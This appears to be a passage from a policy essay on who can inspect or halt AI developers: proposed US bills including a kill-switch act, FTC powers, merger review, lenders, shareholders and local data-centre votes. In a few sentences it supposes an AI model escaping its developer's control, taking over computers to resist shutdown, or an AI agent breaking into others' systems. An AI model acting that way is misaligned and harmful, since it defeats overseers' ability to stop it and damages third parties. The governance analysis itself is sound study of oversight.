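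The government may be able to enforce parts of the accord indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles competition and consumer protection, can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought many cases over broken privacy promises. It might treat a broken safety promise the same way if customers had reason to care about it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman leads the White House's AI task force with the director of national intelligence. The official best placed to bring such a case is therefore also helping to run the accord.

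*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. At the same event, he backed a rapid expansion of data centres. An administration can want both, but it will be less willing to interrupt a large developer if it has promised voters the investment in data centres.

### Which bills would allow inspection or a stop order

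Congress is considering several bills that would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three proposals and has no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the original version in July 2026. That version would have set uniform national standards to avoid different rules in each state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-sponsored it, now leads a revised version without Obernolte. The revised version would let states keep stronger laws,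 as would the other two proposals.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before its release. Independent organisations would do the testing under both MONITOR and FRONTIER. A licence is a strong check because the developer can't proceed without approval, as with Waymo's driving permits. But the developer would need it only for release, so it might be able to use a model internally for months without one.

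The SAFE AI Act would address this more directly by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The government could also impose civil penalties and stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

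A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

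| Bill | Who would look at the model | What the government could stop | Does it reach chips, power or robots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Dangerous models | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The release of any advanced model without approval | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Release, and any model that is an immediate danger | Possibly chips, through limits on what goes into development |
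| AI Kill Switch Act | The bill is mainly about shutdown | Risky models already in use | Only if the shutdown method involves hardware |

None of these bills would create a permit for accelerators, power plants or robots. The closest is a clause in the SAFE AI Act that lets the government make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the most obvious input to limit because it is the easiest to count. But an integrated developer would hold most of the figures on its own chips and have a strong reason to understate them. The government evaluators on site could help if they were allowed into the data centres as well as the laboratory.

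The bills could cover robots indirectly if a frontier model controls them. But a model small enough to run on a robot's onboard computer may not count as a frontier model, even if it could do more physical damage than a chatbot. Workplace and product safety rules would still apply to the robot itself.

If the developer refuses a stop order or can no longer control the model, officials would need someone else to cut the power. The Kill Switch Act would help with an out-of-control model only if the shutdown method didn't depend on computers the model had taken over.

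Congress has passed none of these bills. SAFE has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two main proposals currently have none. Hashim and colleagues consider the timeline SAFE's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until mid-2028. Officials could therefore have the power to halt a model well before they had evaluators inside the company to advise them on when to do so.

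As recently as September, however, a Senate draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Three months later, all three main proposals leave stronger state laws in place.

### Competition review

An AI developer that buys another company can face antitrust review. In the United States, the buyer has to notify the FTC and the Justice Department of most large acquisitions, and then normally has to wait 30 days before completing the deal. The agencies can demand internal documents and sue to block a deal that may substantially reduce competition. An acquisition as large as Alphabet's purchase of the energy developer Intersect would normally go through this process.

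But much of the integration in AI happens without one company buying another. OpenAI hired engineers to design Jalapeño, xAI brought turbines to Southaven, and Anthropic has signed long leases. Companies don't need approval under merger law to build something new, and the law is also hard to apply to partnerships. Between September 2024 and March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic didn't qualify for investigation under its merger rules.

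Competition authorities can obtain detailed information about companies when they investigate. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on the same three partnerships, using information the agency had ordered the companies to provide. Staff found that the deals gave the cloud companies certain consultation and control rights and access to sensitive technical and business information. They were looking for harm to rivals and customers. If an authority found evidence of a badly contained AI agent in a company's files, merger law would give it no grounds to block a deal for that reason.

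AI regulators could borrow a method from competition law. When a competition authority allows a merger on conditions, it sometimes makes the company pay for an independent monitor, who must be approved by the authority and report to it. The developers that signed the White House accord could pay for their auditors on the same terms, with the government approving the auditors and receiving their reports. The auditors would then have less reason to please the developers.

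### Banks and other lenders

Lenders often know more about a new data center campus than the public does. Before paying out each installment of a large construction loan, they typically have an independent engineer visit the site and confirm what the builder has finished. If a loan is secured on the accelerators, as some of CoreWeave's have been, the lender also needs to know their number and location. A regulator could use both kinds of record to check a developer's own count. When a company pays from its own cash, as the richest developers often can, nobody outside the company needs to collect this information.

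A lender can stop construction by refusing further money. If the borrower breaks the loan terms, the lender can also demand early repayment or take over the property. But after a takeover, the lender would want the data centre to keep running and earning rent, so even its strongest power would change the building's owner and might not shut down any chips.

Lenders care about repayment, so they ask whether the tenant can pay and whether the site will have electricity on time. An AI accident might worry them if it threatened the tenant's income, but only after it had happened. Nor are they always independent, since Nvidia has agreed to back financing for OpenAI's data centres and would sell many of the chips that go into them.

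Banks have occasionally agreed to consider more than repayment. Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary framework from 2003, they review the environmental and social risks of large projects before lending. A similar condition could require a borrower to have its models tested or practise its emergency shutdown. The precedent isn't very encouraging, though, because four of the largest American banks left the framework in 2024. A borrower could also look for a lender that didn't impose the condition.

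### What public shareholders learn and what they can change

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and risks. Anthropic's prospectus was far more useful than most AI safety documents for an outsider trying to understand the company's physical stack. Annual and quarterly reports will keep much of this information up to date.

Securities disclosure rules exist to protect investors, so a company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A dangerous test that caused no financial harm might not qualify. American companies must report a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule mainly covers damage to the company's own systems and data. It doesn't clearly cover a company whose AI agent breaks into somebody else's systems. Shareholders can sue if a company misleads them,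 which gives companies a good reason to be honest in official filings, but such cases usually begin after the share price has fallen.

Shareholders who did learn of a danger might be unable to do anything except sell. Anthropic's founders have kept control through a single special share, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The share is held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the choice of most directors. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but doing so wouldn't reduce this vote. Their control ends only once the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

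A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly, so they have less to lose than an ordinary investor if a model has to stop earning money. Of the parties with a say in Anthropic's ownership, the trust comes closest to a real check on the developer. But it can't switch anything off itself and has to work through the directors it elects, who presumably get most of their information from the company. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

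Going public gave outsiders a lot of information about Anthropic but almost no power over it, because the founders have shares with extra votes that let them outvote other investors, as the founders of Alphabet and Meta do. This doesn't necessarily make Anthropic less safe, since public shareholders might well prefer faster growth to more caution, and the founders can now ignore them.

### Data centres on the ballot

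Residents have much less information than shareholders, but they can sometimes stop a data centre before construction. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters decided nearly all of them against the industry. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) names Harwood, North Dakota, as the industry's only win.

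Voters depend less on a developer than its suppliers do, although their town may want the tax revenue. They can act whether or not the developer owns its chips and generators. A developer's own power plant may even give residents more to object to, as it did in Southaven.

Local governments have power only within their own borders, and mostly over new construction. A town can refuse to change its planning rules or can ban large data centres, but an existing site usually keeps the right to operate under the rules that applied when it opened. The developer can also build in the next county. If enough places refuse, computing capacity will grow more slowly, which would slow both careful and careless developers.

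The campaigns were also about local effects rather than AI behaviour. According to Capital B, opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Some may also fear AI, but a vote on land use doesn't depend on which models will run in the building, and the developer can change those models every month without asking the town. A company that keeps losing such votes has a reason to choose a remote site with its own power supply, where fewer neighbours can object and perhaps no utility can disconnect it.
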